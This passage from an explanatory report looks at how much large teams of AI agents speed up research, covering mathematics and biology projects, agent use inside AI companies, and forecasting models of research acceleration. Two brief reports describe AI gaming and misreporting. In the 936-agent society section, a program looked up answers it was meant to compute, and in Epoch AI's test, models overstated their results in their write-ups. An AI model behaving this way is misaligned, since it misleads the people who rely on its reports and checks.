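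The two analyses are also compatible. A team may match a single agent given thousands of times as many tokens, but that is an improvement only if the single agent would benefit from the extra tokens. On the earlier machine-learning task, longer solo attempts hardly helped but small teams did better, so cooperation can sometimes help when more time doesn't.

Speed and ability are also hard to separate for very large problems. If a proof would take one agent 200 years, a team that finishes it in a month has solved a problem that one agent could not solve in practice. This may have happened when OpenAI used 10,000 agents on a famous mathematics problem. Naam acknowledges that he has less data than he would like and that the returns could change, particularly if someone finds a much better way to divide problems among agents.

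### Training models to work together

Most of the models in these experiments had been trained much more to work alone than to work with copies of themselves. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (August 2025) argued that this would change. At the time, developers usually wrote detailed instructions that fixed each agent's role and even the number of agents. Anthropic's Claude Research, for example, used such instructions to divide a question among several copies. It scored 90.2% higher than a single agent on Anthropic's own test but used 3.75 times as many tokens, so the result doesn't show that teamwork was more efficient.

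Epoch AI expected developers to replace these instructions with training by trial and error. If a developer rewards a group of copies for the quality of their combined work, the model can learn when to divide a task, what to tell the other copies and when to work alone. Reasoning had already changed in this way. People once had to tell models to think step by step, but later training made that unnecessary.

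In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Ethan Mollick (2026), who teaches and studies management, says models can learn to organize work themselves. He says he was wrong to expect that people would have to design agent teams much as they design companies. Anthropic's game experiment gives his view some support, since newer models merged far more of their changes and prescribed roles hardly mattered. But the experiment doesn't show whether training in teamwork caused the improvement, because the newer models were also better programmers.

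Coordination can also improve without new training. Cursor's two swarms used the same models, so the large fall in conflicting edits came entirely from redesigning the system around them. It is therefore risky to treat any measured value of λ as a fixed property of AI agents. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects returns to rise as developers learn to make agents coordinate productively.

The gain from better teamwork depends on the task. Better teamwork could remove most of the losses in CooperBench, because a single agent could already do the work that two agents failed to do together. But it could not make Chai's simulated search much more than 30 times as fast, because even perfectly coordinated agents would have to wait for each layer of results.

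## What large numbers of agents have done in real research

Most controlled comparisons of agent teams use no more than about a hundred agents. In 2026, AI companies used far more on open research problems, but they were seeking results and seldom measured how those results depended on the number of agents.

### 10,000 agents and the Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a moving fluid, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a three-dimensional fluid that starts out smooth could develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The question was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI announced a proof that such a singularity can form. In the proof, a smooth force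 acts on a fluid at rest and creates a vortex that spirals inward, stretching and speeding up as it shrinks, while its energy stays finite.

On September 1, OpenAI set a new internal model to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. It divided the agents into groups whose members could message one another, and gave different groups different versions of each problem. In the first major result, nearly 100 agents working for about 50 hours showed that a singularity can form in the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity (the fluid's internal friction). OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. The group that found the Navier–Stokes proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents started.

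The work on Navier–Stokes took about 130 billion output tokens. Epoch AI equates eight hours of a person's thought with 240,000 tokens, which makes this roughly 2,200 years of full-time thinking. The agents sent 2.7 million messages. On average, an agent wrote 48,000 tokens between messages, about as much as a person thinks in an hour and a half. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens for all the problems would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At those prices, Navier–Stokes would have cost about $6.5 million, which is consistent with the "millions of dollars" that executives mentioned in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

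Smithsonian Magazine describes the agents as largely autonomous, while Quanta Magazine says OpenAI's mathematicians directed them. Both descriptions seem fair, since the agents found the proof but people chose the problems, wrote the prompts and decided where to concentrate the agents. People also encouraged groups of agents to try different approaches, then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect each group's most useful insights for the others. The group that succeeded had this kind of guidance.

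GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours to do this for the 166-page paper, and concludes that AI lowered the cost by four orders of magnitude. But this compares hours of human labour with elapsed time. If 1,000 agents worked for all 17 hours, they spent 17,000 agent-hours, and the ratio of human hours to AI hours falls from about 7,800 to about eight.

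According to Scientific American, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, had spent about a year working on the same family of problems with help from Anthropic's models, using an approach that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had developed. On August 15 they proved that a singularity can form in the Euler equations when an outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI started its effort after hearing rumours that it later traced to Buckmaster and Alpöge. Buckmaster alleged that the company had learned of their progress and adopted their method.

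Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, denied this. He said the company's model had solved its version of the Euler problem, which has no outside force, with a totally different method. But Scientific American reports that the full Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, but that it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. It acknowledges that the pair were first to solve the Euler problem with a force.

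The dispute also makes it unclear whether the proof needed 10,000 agents. The agents could search a stored copy of the internet, which may have included earlier papers on the approach. If they started from a promising human idea, far fewer agents might have been enough to finish the proof.

### The missing smaller group

Nobody has reported comparing 100 agents with 1,000 on the same problem, using the same model and hints. Without that comparison, very different explanations fit the same success. The probabilities below are invented.

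| Possible explanation | Chance of success with 100 agents | 1,000 agents | 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is so good that each agent has a 1 in 50 chance alone | 87% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Each agent has a 1 in 2,000 chance alone | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| The proof needs more combined insights than 1,000 agents can produce | 0 | 0 | 99% |

OpenAI observed only the outcome in the last column, where the three explanations barely differ. If the first row is correct, nearly all the agents were unnecessary, but if the third is correct, a company with a tenth as many agents would have got nothing.

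OpenAI's groups varied in size, but they also worked on different problems with different prompts, and the company switched to a better version of the model partway through. The Euler result is limited evidence that a hundred agents running this model can make a lot of progress. Those agents used about 5,000 agent-hours, under 1% of what 10,000 agents would use in 88 hours. But OpenAI had listed the Euler problem among the easier ones, and the Navier–Stokes agents started with its solution.

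A good test would give several problems to groups of different sizes, because the result of a single run at each size could be luck. It would also give some of the smaller groups more time, since 1,000 agents need about 37 days to do as much work as 10,000 do in 88 hours. If the smaller groups then succeeded as often, the extra agents would only have saved time. Repeating the large run ten times would cost $65 million, at $6.5 million per run, which may be why nobody has done it.

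### Reading a brain atlas in 32 minutes

The biotechnology company PerturbAI wanted to know what certain genes do in the brain. Scientists used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to disrupt 1,947 disease-linked genes in mice, then measured gene activity in about 7.7 million brain cells, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind Finds Mouse-Brain Research Leads in 32 Minutes* (2026). The experiment produced far more results than the scientists could easily interpret. OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* describes a joint project with PerturbAI and Scripps Research to find the leads worth following up.

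The project used 1,946 agents, perhaps one for nearly every gene. They analysed how cells had responded, searched the scientific literature and connected the results to known biology. The system then combined their findings into a map of genes, cell responses and possible mechanisms. The work took 32 minutes. PerturbAI estimates that people working through the analysis and literature in sequence would need several months to a year, but 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI联手PerturbAI* (2026), a Chinese news report, points out that no human team did the same work alongside the agents for comparison.

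If all the agents ran for the full 32 minutes, they used about 1,040 agent-hours, or 26 working weeks of 40 hours, which is within the company's estimate for people. So each agent worked at roughly a person's pace, and almost all the time saved came from running so many at once. A single agent working around the clock would have needed about six weeks. The work suited a large team unusually well because one gene's results can mostly be read without waiting for another's.

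Biology experts compared some of the system's reports with reports by a single agent, without knowing which was which. They judged novelty, supporting evidence, confidence and priority for further study, and preferred the large team's explanation 75% of the time. Unlike the Navier–Stokes effort, this project compared the results of many agents with those of fewer. But comparing one agent with nearly 2,000 doesn't show whether 200 would have done as well, and experts can prefer an explanation that turns out to be false. The leads still need laboratory tests, and EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026) notes that the preprint does not demonstrate a wider gain in scientific productivity.

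### Anthropic's search for CRISPR-like systems

CRISPR tools come from a defence system in bacteria, and biologists search DNA databases for other natural systems that might be as useful. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR in a 21-hour search. That is about 20,000 agent-hours, roughly the number of hours one person works in ten years of full-time employment. As of early October, nobody knew what the system does.

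Here too, people had been working on the same thing. In CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

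If Mestre is right that the findings match, a human team made the same discovery without 950 agents. The agents may still have been much faster. But if someone pointed them to a promising family of enzymes, the 21 hours don't include the time that person had spent learning which enzymes to study.

### A society of 936 agents

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment led by alphaXiv, a site for discussing preprints. In the experiment, 936 agents from 35 human laboratories chose and carried out their own studies and shared a preprint server. They wrote 936 studies, mostly about training or testing small language models. The experiment grew out of work such as *AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025), in which groups of agents built on one another's reports. A shared archive could help agents keep track of directions that failed, which existing research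 agents tend to lose track of, according to *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026).

The human operators supplied hardware, budgets and topics, and left the coding and writing to the agents. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. The agents sent around 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they had created. In the final week, one laboratory's agents founded a journal.

The agents were good at checking results when they ran the code. In their audits, they reproduced every headline claim they tested. Before publishing, 20 of the first laboratory's 62 agents openly corrected at least one of their own claims. When a shortage of credit stopped the journal's referees, its agent editor read the code behind three submissions and found a serious flaw in each within 15 minutes. One program looked up the answers it was supposed to work out. After the editor's warning, another agent checked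 its own study, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

Referees did much worse when they read only the text. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because the authors now disclosed the problem. An objection was therefore almost no evidence that the flaw was still there. When an editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data, 77 of the 156 major criticisms and 24 of the 120 minor ones overturned the study's main conclusion. The journal paid only $52.65 for 1,408 reviews, but a review isn't worth much unless someone tests it against the code.

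The agents also had trouble interpreting results. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported finding no effect, the agents treated this as proof that no effect exists, although a small experiment can easily miss one.

In one of two assessments of novelty, the researchers had two Gemini models rate 202 agent studies and matched human preprints on a ten-point scale, without showing the models who had written them. The agents' papers scored about two points higher for rigour and for keeping claims within the evidence, but 0.39 points lower for novelty and 0.30 lower for significance. These ratings are weak evidence because the Gemini models judged only the text, and in a separate check all 21 text-only judges failed a simple test that used papers with scrambled words.

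The second method compared the contributions of 125 agent studies and 166 human papers on continual learning (how a model can keep learning without forgetting). Leading conferences had accepted the human papers.

| | Human papers | Agent studies |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting | 90% | 20% |
| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method | 76% | 11% |

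The comparison is uneven because the conferences had already rejected most of the human papers they received, while the agent studies had passed no such filter. Leading conferences accept roughly a quarter of submissions, which would be about 31 of the 125 agent studies. If reviewers had picked the best 31, up to 25 of them (80%) could have introduced something new, and at most 14 (45%) could have offered a successful fix. Selection could therefore explain most of the gap in novelty but only part of the gap in successful fixes, and only if reviewers had selected perfectly.

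The society produced many studies, but they rarely built on one another. Chains of citations were no longer than expected by chance, so the society was closer to 936 separate projects than to one large one. In controlled trials, agents that saw each other's scores converged on an early leader instead of exploring. The papers also did not improve as more laboratories joined. The agents' overall advantage in the Gemini ratings came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results.

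### Agents inside AI companies

At OpenAI, most agents work in small groups for individual researchers. They write code, fix faults, monitor training runs and analyse experiments. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarizes the company's November report, according to which over two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once on a typical day's peak. The agents completed a growing share of the tasks that researchers gave them:

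| Time the task would take a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The mix of tasks changed, so part of this improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate. Success also varied greatly by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for running models. In its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge outcomes and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If those tasks failed more often than the rest, the true success rates were lower.

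Spending on agents grew much faster than success. The median researcher used almost no agent time in February, about $600 a day by mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, found the same rapid growth, and the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. Running time grew more slowly than spending, from 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday in August to 5.7 in October, so researchers were probably using more expensive models or settings.

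It is harder to say how much extra research the money bought. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI had also acquired much more compute, which would allow more experiments even without agents. Chips seem to have been scarce. When new security rules in August cut the chips allocated to one class of model by 59% within a week, about 85% of the freed capacity went to other models, so researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting. If chips were already the limit, more agents could help choose better experiments and prepare them sooner, but couldn't run many more.

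Agents took over some work completely. One team at OpenAI stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems because attendance had dropped so low. But people kept control of priorities, and high-level planning made up only a tiny share of what the agents wrote. Interviewees criticized the agents' research judgement. They said the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra covered in the interviews came from people, but that Codex had helped produce key insights about training for GPT-6.2 Astra.

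In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to have frontier agents for three months. If six people with agents do as much work as ten without, each does the work of about 1.7 people. At 5.7 agent-workdays per person, each agent-workday then adds only about an eighth of a human workday. The answers were guesses about a hypothetical trade, but they suggest that counting agent hours greatly overstates the added labour.

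Benchmarks may overstate how much agents can do, too. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of how long a task, measured in human working time, agents can complete with 80% reliability. Estimates based on METR's benchmark were 33 times as long as OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google found. Some gap is unsurprising because METR's tasks need little knowledge of a particular company. But Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million workers relies partly on those tasks, and a count based on real research would probably be much lower.

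Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision, and some of the ratings came from Claude itself. In an outside assessment, METR found that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase, but this was not a controlled experiment, and more chips or better human ideas could also produce a faster rate.

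### Inventing a training method

Ordinary AI research benchmarks are a poor guide to such gains. METR (2026) points out that most either have no human baseline or use only the score a person reached in 8 or 40 hours. It adds that an agent may improve results on a simple textbook problem without being able to improve methods that experts have refined for years.

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) gave models a harder task, which was to invent a training method as good as a recent human-developed one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, even after thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, though neither fully solved the problem. They already knew of the method, so their scores don't show whether they could have invented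 it.

The test did not use thousands of agents, so it can't rule out that a large team would have found the method. Training methods, like proofs in Lean, can be checked fairly objectively, which would have helped a large team. But each check requires training a model, so 10,000 agents with 10,000 ideas would need enough chips to test them all.

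## How much faster research would go

A company with 10,000 ideas and enough chips to test ten of them gains almost nothing from another 10,000 ideas. It gains more from extra chips, or from a researcher who can pick the best ten. An estimate of how much AI copies would speed up research therefore has to account for labour, experiment compute and research taste.

The AI Futures Project, the group that published *AI 2027*, released a forecasting model in December 2025 that does this explicitly. In the AI Futures Model,

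*research effort = research taste × experiment throughput*

Experiment throughput is the rate at which a company completes experiments, and it depends on coding labour and experiment compute. A team that chooses experiments twice as well makes progress twice as fast with the same throughput.

### Labour and chips as complements

Economists call two inputs complements if plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of the other. A bakery with one oven, for example, gains little from a tenth baker. The AI Futures Model represents this with a constant-elasticity production function:

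*X = (α × C^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)*

*X* is throughput, *C* is experiment compute and *L* is coding labour. All three equal 1 at the start. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters compared with labour. The substitution parameter ρ sets how easily compute and labour can replace each other.

The elasticity in the function's name is 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). It is roughly the percentage by which a cost-minimizing company raises its ratio of labour to compute when labour becomes 1% cheaper relative to compute. Labour and compute are complements when the elasticity is below 1, which happens when ρ is negative. The model's central value for ρ is −0.155, so the elasticity is 0.87 and the two are mild complements.

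Each input also has diminishing returns. The model raises coding labour to the power λ = 0.5, so a thousandfold increase counts as 32-fold. This exponent is within the range of estimates from human science. The model raises experiment compute to the power 0.65.

Suppose experiment compute stays fixed, and unlimited coding labour could raise throughput at most 15 times. The 15 is only an illustration. As labour grows without limit, *L^ρ* shrinks to zero and throughput approaches α^(1/ρ). Setting this equal to 15 gives an α of about 0.657. A thousandfold increase in coding labour then raises throughput to

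*(0.657 + 0.343 × 31.6^(−0.155))^(−1/0.155) ≈ 2.7*

The forecasters were very unsure about the ceiling, and their 90% interval for it ran from 2 to about 200.

| Ceiling with unlimited coding labour | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| 50 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 9.9 |
| 200 | 1.9 | 5.5 | 19 |

Even a million times the labour leaves throughput far below the higher ceilings. Increasing experiment compute helps much more than increasing labour by the same factor. With a ceiling of 15, ten times the compute multiplies throughput by 2.6, almost as much as a thousand times the labour does. Making both increases together multiplies it by 8.2, more than the product of the two separate gains.

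The results also depend on ρ. With the same α, a thousandfold increase in labour would give 3.3 with no ceiling if ρ were 0, but only 1.5 if ρ were −1, and further labour would then add almost nothing. Data on four AI companies' spending between 2014 and 2024 don't show which value is closer to the truth. They suggest that labour replaces compute easily if researchers need raw compute, but hardly at all if they need experiments close in size to the largest models.

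### Chips for workers or for experiments

Running AI researchers could leave less compute for experiments, because both use the same chips. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* makes this a central objection to forecasts of rapid acceleration. It guesses, very roughly, that AI companies use 60% of their compute to serve customers, 30% to train the next model and 10% for experiments, and it argues that the shortage of experiment compute is what limits research. It concludes that a company should run no copies of an AI researcher whose ideas are no better than those of the best human researcher.

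Whether that is right depends on how much compute each copy needs. The magazine quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team, who thought the programme would go maybe five times as fast with ten times the compute. This implies raising compute to the power 0.7, since 10^0.7 is about 5. Suppose, then, that

*speed = (people and copies)^0.3 × (experiment compute)^0.7*

with both terms equal to 1 at the start. The company has 1,000 researchers, and each copy is exactly as good as one of them. The 0.3 and the size of the staff are invented.

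| Copies the research chips could run if they ran nothing else | Best share of chips for copies | Speed of research |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 23% | 1.2 times |
| 100,000 | 29% | 2.2 times |
| 1 million | 30% | 4.3 times |

If the company's chips could run fewer than about 2,300 copies, it should run none, because losing the experiments on the first chip it moved would slow research more than the added labour would speed it up. If the chips could run a million copies, moving 1% of the chips would double the speed of research. The magazine's conclusion is therefore plausible for the first AI researchers if they have to think at enormous length, but Greenblatt expected that period to last only a few months.

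### The AI 2027 multipliers

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimated how much faster research would go in the original *AI 2027* scenario. With a superhuman coder, a company could use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many agents as it had human researchers. Each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder, but people would still choose the experiments.

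They guessed that coding would go about 100 times as fast overall, but that research would go only about five times as fast, because it would still have to wait for experiments and for people's decisions. They built up the estimate from these parts:

| Change | Effect on research speed |
|---|---|
| Giving the most important project all the compute for a time | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Using smaller experiments where possible | 1.2 to 2 times |
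| Wasting less compute on bugs and failed runs | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Testing more in each experiment | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| Blind spots that identical copies share | 0.8 to 1 times |

The largest gain comes from keeping chips busy. A team that normally has a fifth of the company's compute might go only 1.5 times as fast with all of it, because the chips would sit idle while the team wrote code. If writing the code took almost no time, the team could go nearly five times as fast.

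Together the ranges give a median of 5.8, and Kokotajlo and Lifland settled on 5. The same method gave 417 for an AI that could do the best researcher's whole job. They rejected that figure as too high and acknowledged that it also counts against their estimate of 5.

For the full AI researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland relied on surveys instead. If researchers think 30 times as fast, each has a thirtieth of the usual compute per hour of thought. They estimated that this would cut progress per hour of thought to 22%, leaving a speedup of about 7. They multiplied this by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best, then roughly halved the result because the copies would be so alike. This gave a speedup of 26. A second estimate, based on Forethought's interviews, came to 24, but it isn't fully independent because it uses the same factor of 2.5.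 They chose 25.

The 22% has weak support. It is extrapolated from a guess that researchers with a tenth of their compute would work at 40% of their usual speed. The six AI safety researchers who answered the underlying poll gave a median of 60%, which Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered because work at leading companies needs more compute. Using 60% would roughly double the final multiplier. The remark about Gemini implies about 20%, which would cut the multiplier to about 11.

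With an illustrative ceiling of 15, the AI Futures Model's formula gives a speedup of less than 5 for the same superhuman coders. Research goes 2.7 times as fast if they are treated as 900 times the labour, or 3.8 times as fast if the penalty for parallel work applies only to their numbers and not to their speed. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its forecast for full coding automation three to five years later, largely because it expected smaller speedups along the way.

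Others also expect a speedup of less than 25 times from automating the whole job. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that software progress would initially speed up by between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8.

One of the scenario's early predictions looks reasonable so far. As Lifland recalled in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, the scenario predicted that AI would make software progress 1.5 times as fast by early 2026. METR's figure of 1.9 for Anthropic's models later that year is similar, though extra chips may explain part of that speedup.

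### Better choice of experiments

Researchers' taste could matter more than how many there are. In the AI Futures Model, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher. With a ceiling of 15, raising taste from the median to that level would therefore speed up progress more than multiplying coding labour by 1,000.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured one part of this skill, how well a researcher designs experiments and learns from them once someone has chosen the problem. They gave 20 models eight AI research problems, such as selecting training data, and recruited 24 human experts to attempt the same problems. The model or expert only described experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent did the programming. Each attempt could use one H100 for up to 40 hours.

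Each model's multiplier measured how much less chip time it needed than the best human attempt did to reach the same result. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The leading models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

With a multiplier of 2.3, AI researchers are worth running even where copies of equal quality would not be. Suppose the company gave 5% of its research chips to AI researchers that chose experiments 2.3 times as well. By the earlier formula, research would go about 1.7 times as fast, even if the AI researchers added no other labour.

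How many chips such researchers take from experiments depends on how large the experiments are. An Opus 5.5 attempt cost $282 on average, including $100 for 40 chip-hours at Jaffe and Sherburn's rental price. Running the model therefore cost $182, nearly twice as much as running the experiments. If the experiments had used a thousand chips for 40 hours, the same amount of thinking would have added only about 0.2% to the cost.

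More thinking also seemed to improve the choice of experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while experiments ran, it used compute 1.38 times as efficiently, for 53% more total cost. The interval for that estimate, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, so there may have been no improvement. If the gain is real, the extra thinking would be expensive for one-chip experiments but very cheap for large ones.

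The fast trend calls for some caution because the quality of the models' final results, regardless of compute, doubled only every 14.6 months and did not accelerate. Results usually improve slowly late in an attempt, so a slightly better method can save a lot of compute without producing a much better result.

The tasks were also unusually easy to score. On four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, and Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The comparison puts the model at a disadvantage, because the experts had been able to see their scores, but real research often lacks a clear score. Unlike the strongest experts, Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to see whether an improvement was just chance.

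None of the 540 classified model solutions contained a truly new component. None of the human solutions did either, so the result reflects the tasks more than a difference between models and people.

### The slow company

Greenblatt and Lifland estimate the speedup without a formula, by comparing imaginary companies that have equal research compute. SlowCorp has 800 people working for a week, and NormalCorp has 4,000 working for a year. They guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved.

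AutomatedCorp improves on NormalCorp by at least as much as NormalCorp improves on SlowCorp. It has 50 times NormalCorp's working time, 50 times its staff, and only world-class researchers. They argue that it should make progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and their best guess is about 20 times. To allow for crowding, they use a λ of 0.7 between SlowCorp and NormalCorp but only 0.3 between NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp.

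The comparison works best if labour and compute aren't complements. Using their values of λ, and an α of 0.657 as before, the production function gives these results for labour alone:

| ρ | How much slower SlowCorp is than NormalCorp | How much faster AutomatedCorp is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6 times | 5.7 times |
| −0.155 | 9 times | 3.8 times |
| −1 | 54 times | 1.5 times |

With the AI Futures Model's value of ρ, SlowCorp is about as slow as Greenblatt and Lifland guess, but AutomatedCorp's extra labour alone speeds research up less than fourfold. Multiplying by 3.7 for better taste brings AutomatedCorp's speedup to about 14, fairly close to their estimate of 20. The extra labour and the better taste contribute about equally to this speedup. The 3.7 may be slightly too high, because NormalCorp already has some excellent people.

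Greenblatt and Lifland consider a version of this objection. Companies presumably balance their spending on staff and chips, so losing labour might slow research more than gaining labour would speed it up. They doubt that this matters much, because the compute available for AI research grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2025 without the extra compute becoming useless.

In a forum discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* (2025), a commenter replied that the relevant quantity is the number of experiments close in size to the largest models, and that this number did not grow in the same way. If experiments had been capped at the size of the leading ones of 2012, the extra compute might well have stopped helping.

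They also ask readers to imagine aliens who think 50 times as slowly as people. The aliens could run the same thought experiment and conclude that working at human speed would hardly help them, which seems wrong. They therefore see little reason to expect gains to run out just above human speed. But if research inputs are complements, gains can shrink with each step even if human speed is not a special point. With a ρ of −0.155, the aliens would gain ninefold by reaching NormalCorp's level, and the next step of similar size would give less than a fourfold gain.

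### When research improves the researchers

Better AI can speed up research again, so the initial speedup may grow or fade. In the AI Futures Model,

*growth rate of S = taste × throughput ÷ S^β*

where *S* is software efficiency, or how much capability a company gets from a given amount of compute, and β measures how much harder progress becomes as *S* rises. Suppose throughput stays fixed and taste grows in proportion to *S^m*. The growth rate is then proportional to *S^(m − β)*.

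If *m* is larger than β, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last, which the AI Futures Project calls a taste-only singularity. Each doubling takes 13% less time than the last if *m* is 0.2 larger than β, and 15% more if it is 0.2 smaller.

So how fast research taste improves matters a great deal. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) doesn't treat taste as a separate skill, but warns that progress after full automation could be faster than its model predicts if superhuman taste makes research far more efficient.

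Jaffe and Sherburn put their measured rate into the AI Futures Model, using settings that Kokotajlo chose in August 2026. The chance of a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the recent trend continues and that models improve at choosing problems as quickly as they improve at designing experiments.

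They also applied it to an economic model by Cunningham and colleagues, in which AI progress sustains itself if research effort rises by at least 0.154 for each point on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Cunningham and colleagues had estimated a rise of about 0.09 without counting taste. Better taste could add up to 0.151. If AI did all the research, that would be enough across most of the range of assumptions. If a third of research spending still went to people, progress could sustain itself only under more optimistic assumptions, and it could not do so at all if experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

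*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) concludes that greater capability can't keep progress growing exponentially without gains in efficiency. In its model, exponential progress requires a growing number of researchers. More capable AI raises the limit on what research can achieve but doesn't add researchers. Efficiency gains add them by letting more copies run on the same chips, much as population growth adds human researchers. The AI Futures Model can give a different answer because better research taste makes every experiment more valuable, even if the number of researchers stays the same.

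### Limits on working in parallel

In the AI Futures Model, throughput has a ceiling because the company runs short of experiment compute. Trammell argues that a ceiling would remain even with unlimited chips. With a constant λ of 0.5 and nothing else scarce, a trillion times as many researchers would do research a million times as fast. He considers this implausible because some steps must follow others, and because researchers need some way to divide their work and combine the results.

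He calls the means of doing this parallelization technology. One example is Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of agents. Another would be a simulator accurate enough for factory engineers to test many changes at once. His idea can be written simply as

*progress per year = the smaller of what the researchers could achieve and what parallelization technology allows*

Here, progress means the absolute increase in technology, so each doubling requires twice as much progress as the last. As an invented example, suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and each doubling lets the researchers achieve four times as much per year. The next table gives the resulting length of each doubling, in months, for Trammell's three cases.

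| Growth of the parallelization limit with each doubling of technology | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least fourfold, so it keeps up with the researchers | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Threefold, so it outpaces technology but not the researchers | 12 | 8 | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Twofold, so it only keeps pace with technology | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

In the first case, the usual forecast of an explosion holds. In the second, the explosion still happens but takes longer. In the third, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

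Past growth can't show which case applies, so Trammell suggests a test. Larger and larger groups of agents would get the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and researchers would measure how far each group gets in a fixed time. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly the limit rises.

The limit may not be low, because AI researchers should be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies don't need years of training, and they presumably won't leave to start a rival company. Trammell accepts that such advantages could raise the limit a great deal, but only once. Raising it further would require coordination to keep improving. Cursor nearly eliminated conflicting edits by redesigning its swarm without changing the models, which suggests that coordination can improve quickly. But the swarm was working on a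 programming task with a detailed specification, and better coordination doesn't shorten a series of experiments that must run in order.

### Which assumptions matter most

The last table starts from the thousandfold increase in coding labour, with a λ of 0.5, a ρ of −0.155 and a ceiling of 15, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| None | 2.7 times |
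| λ is 0.3 | 1.9 times |
| λ is 0.7 | 3.6 times |
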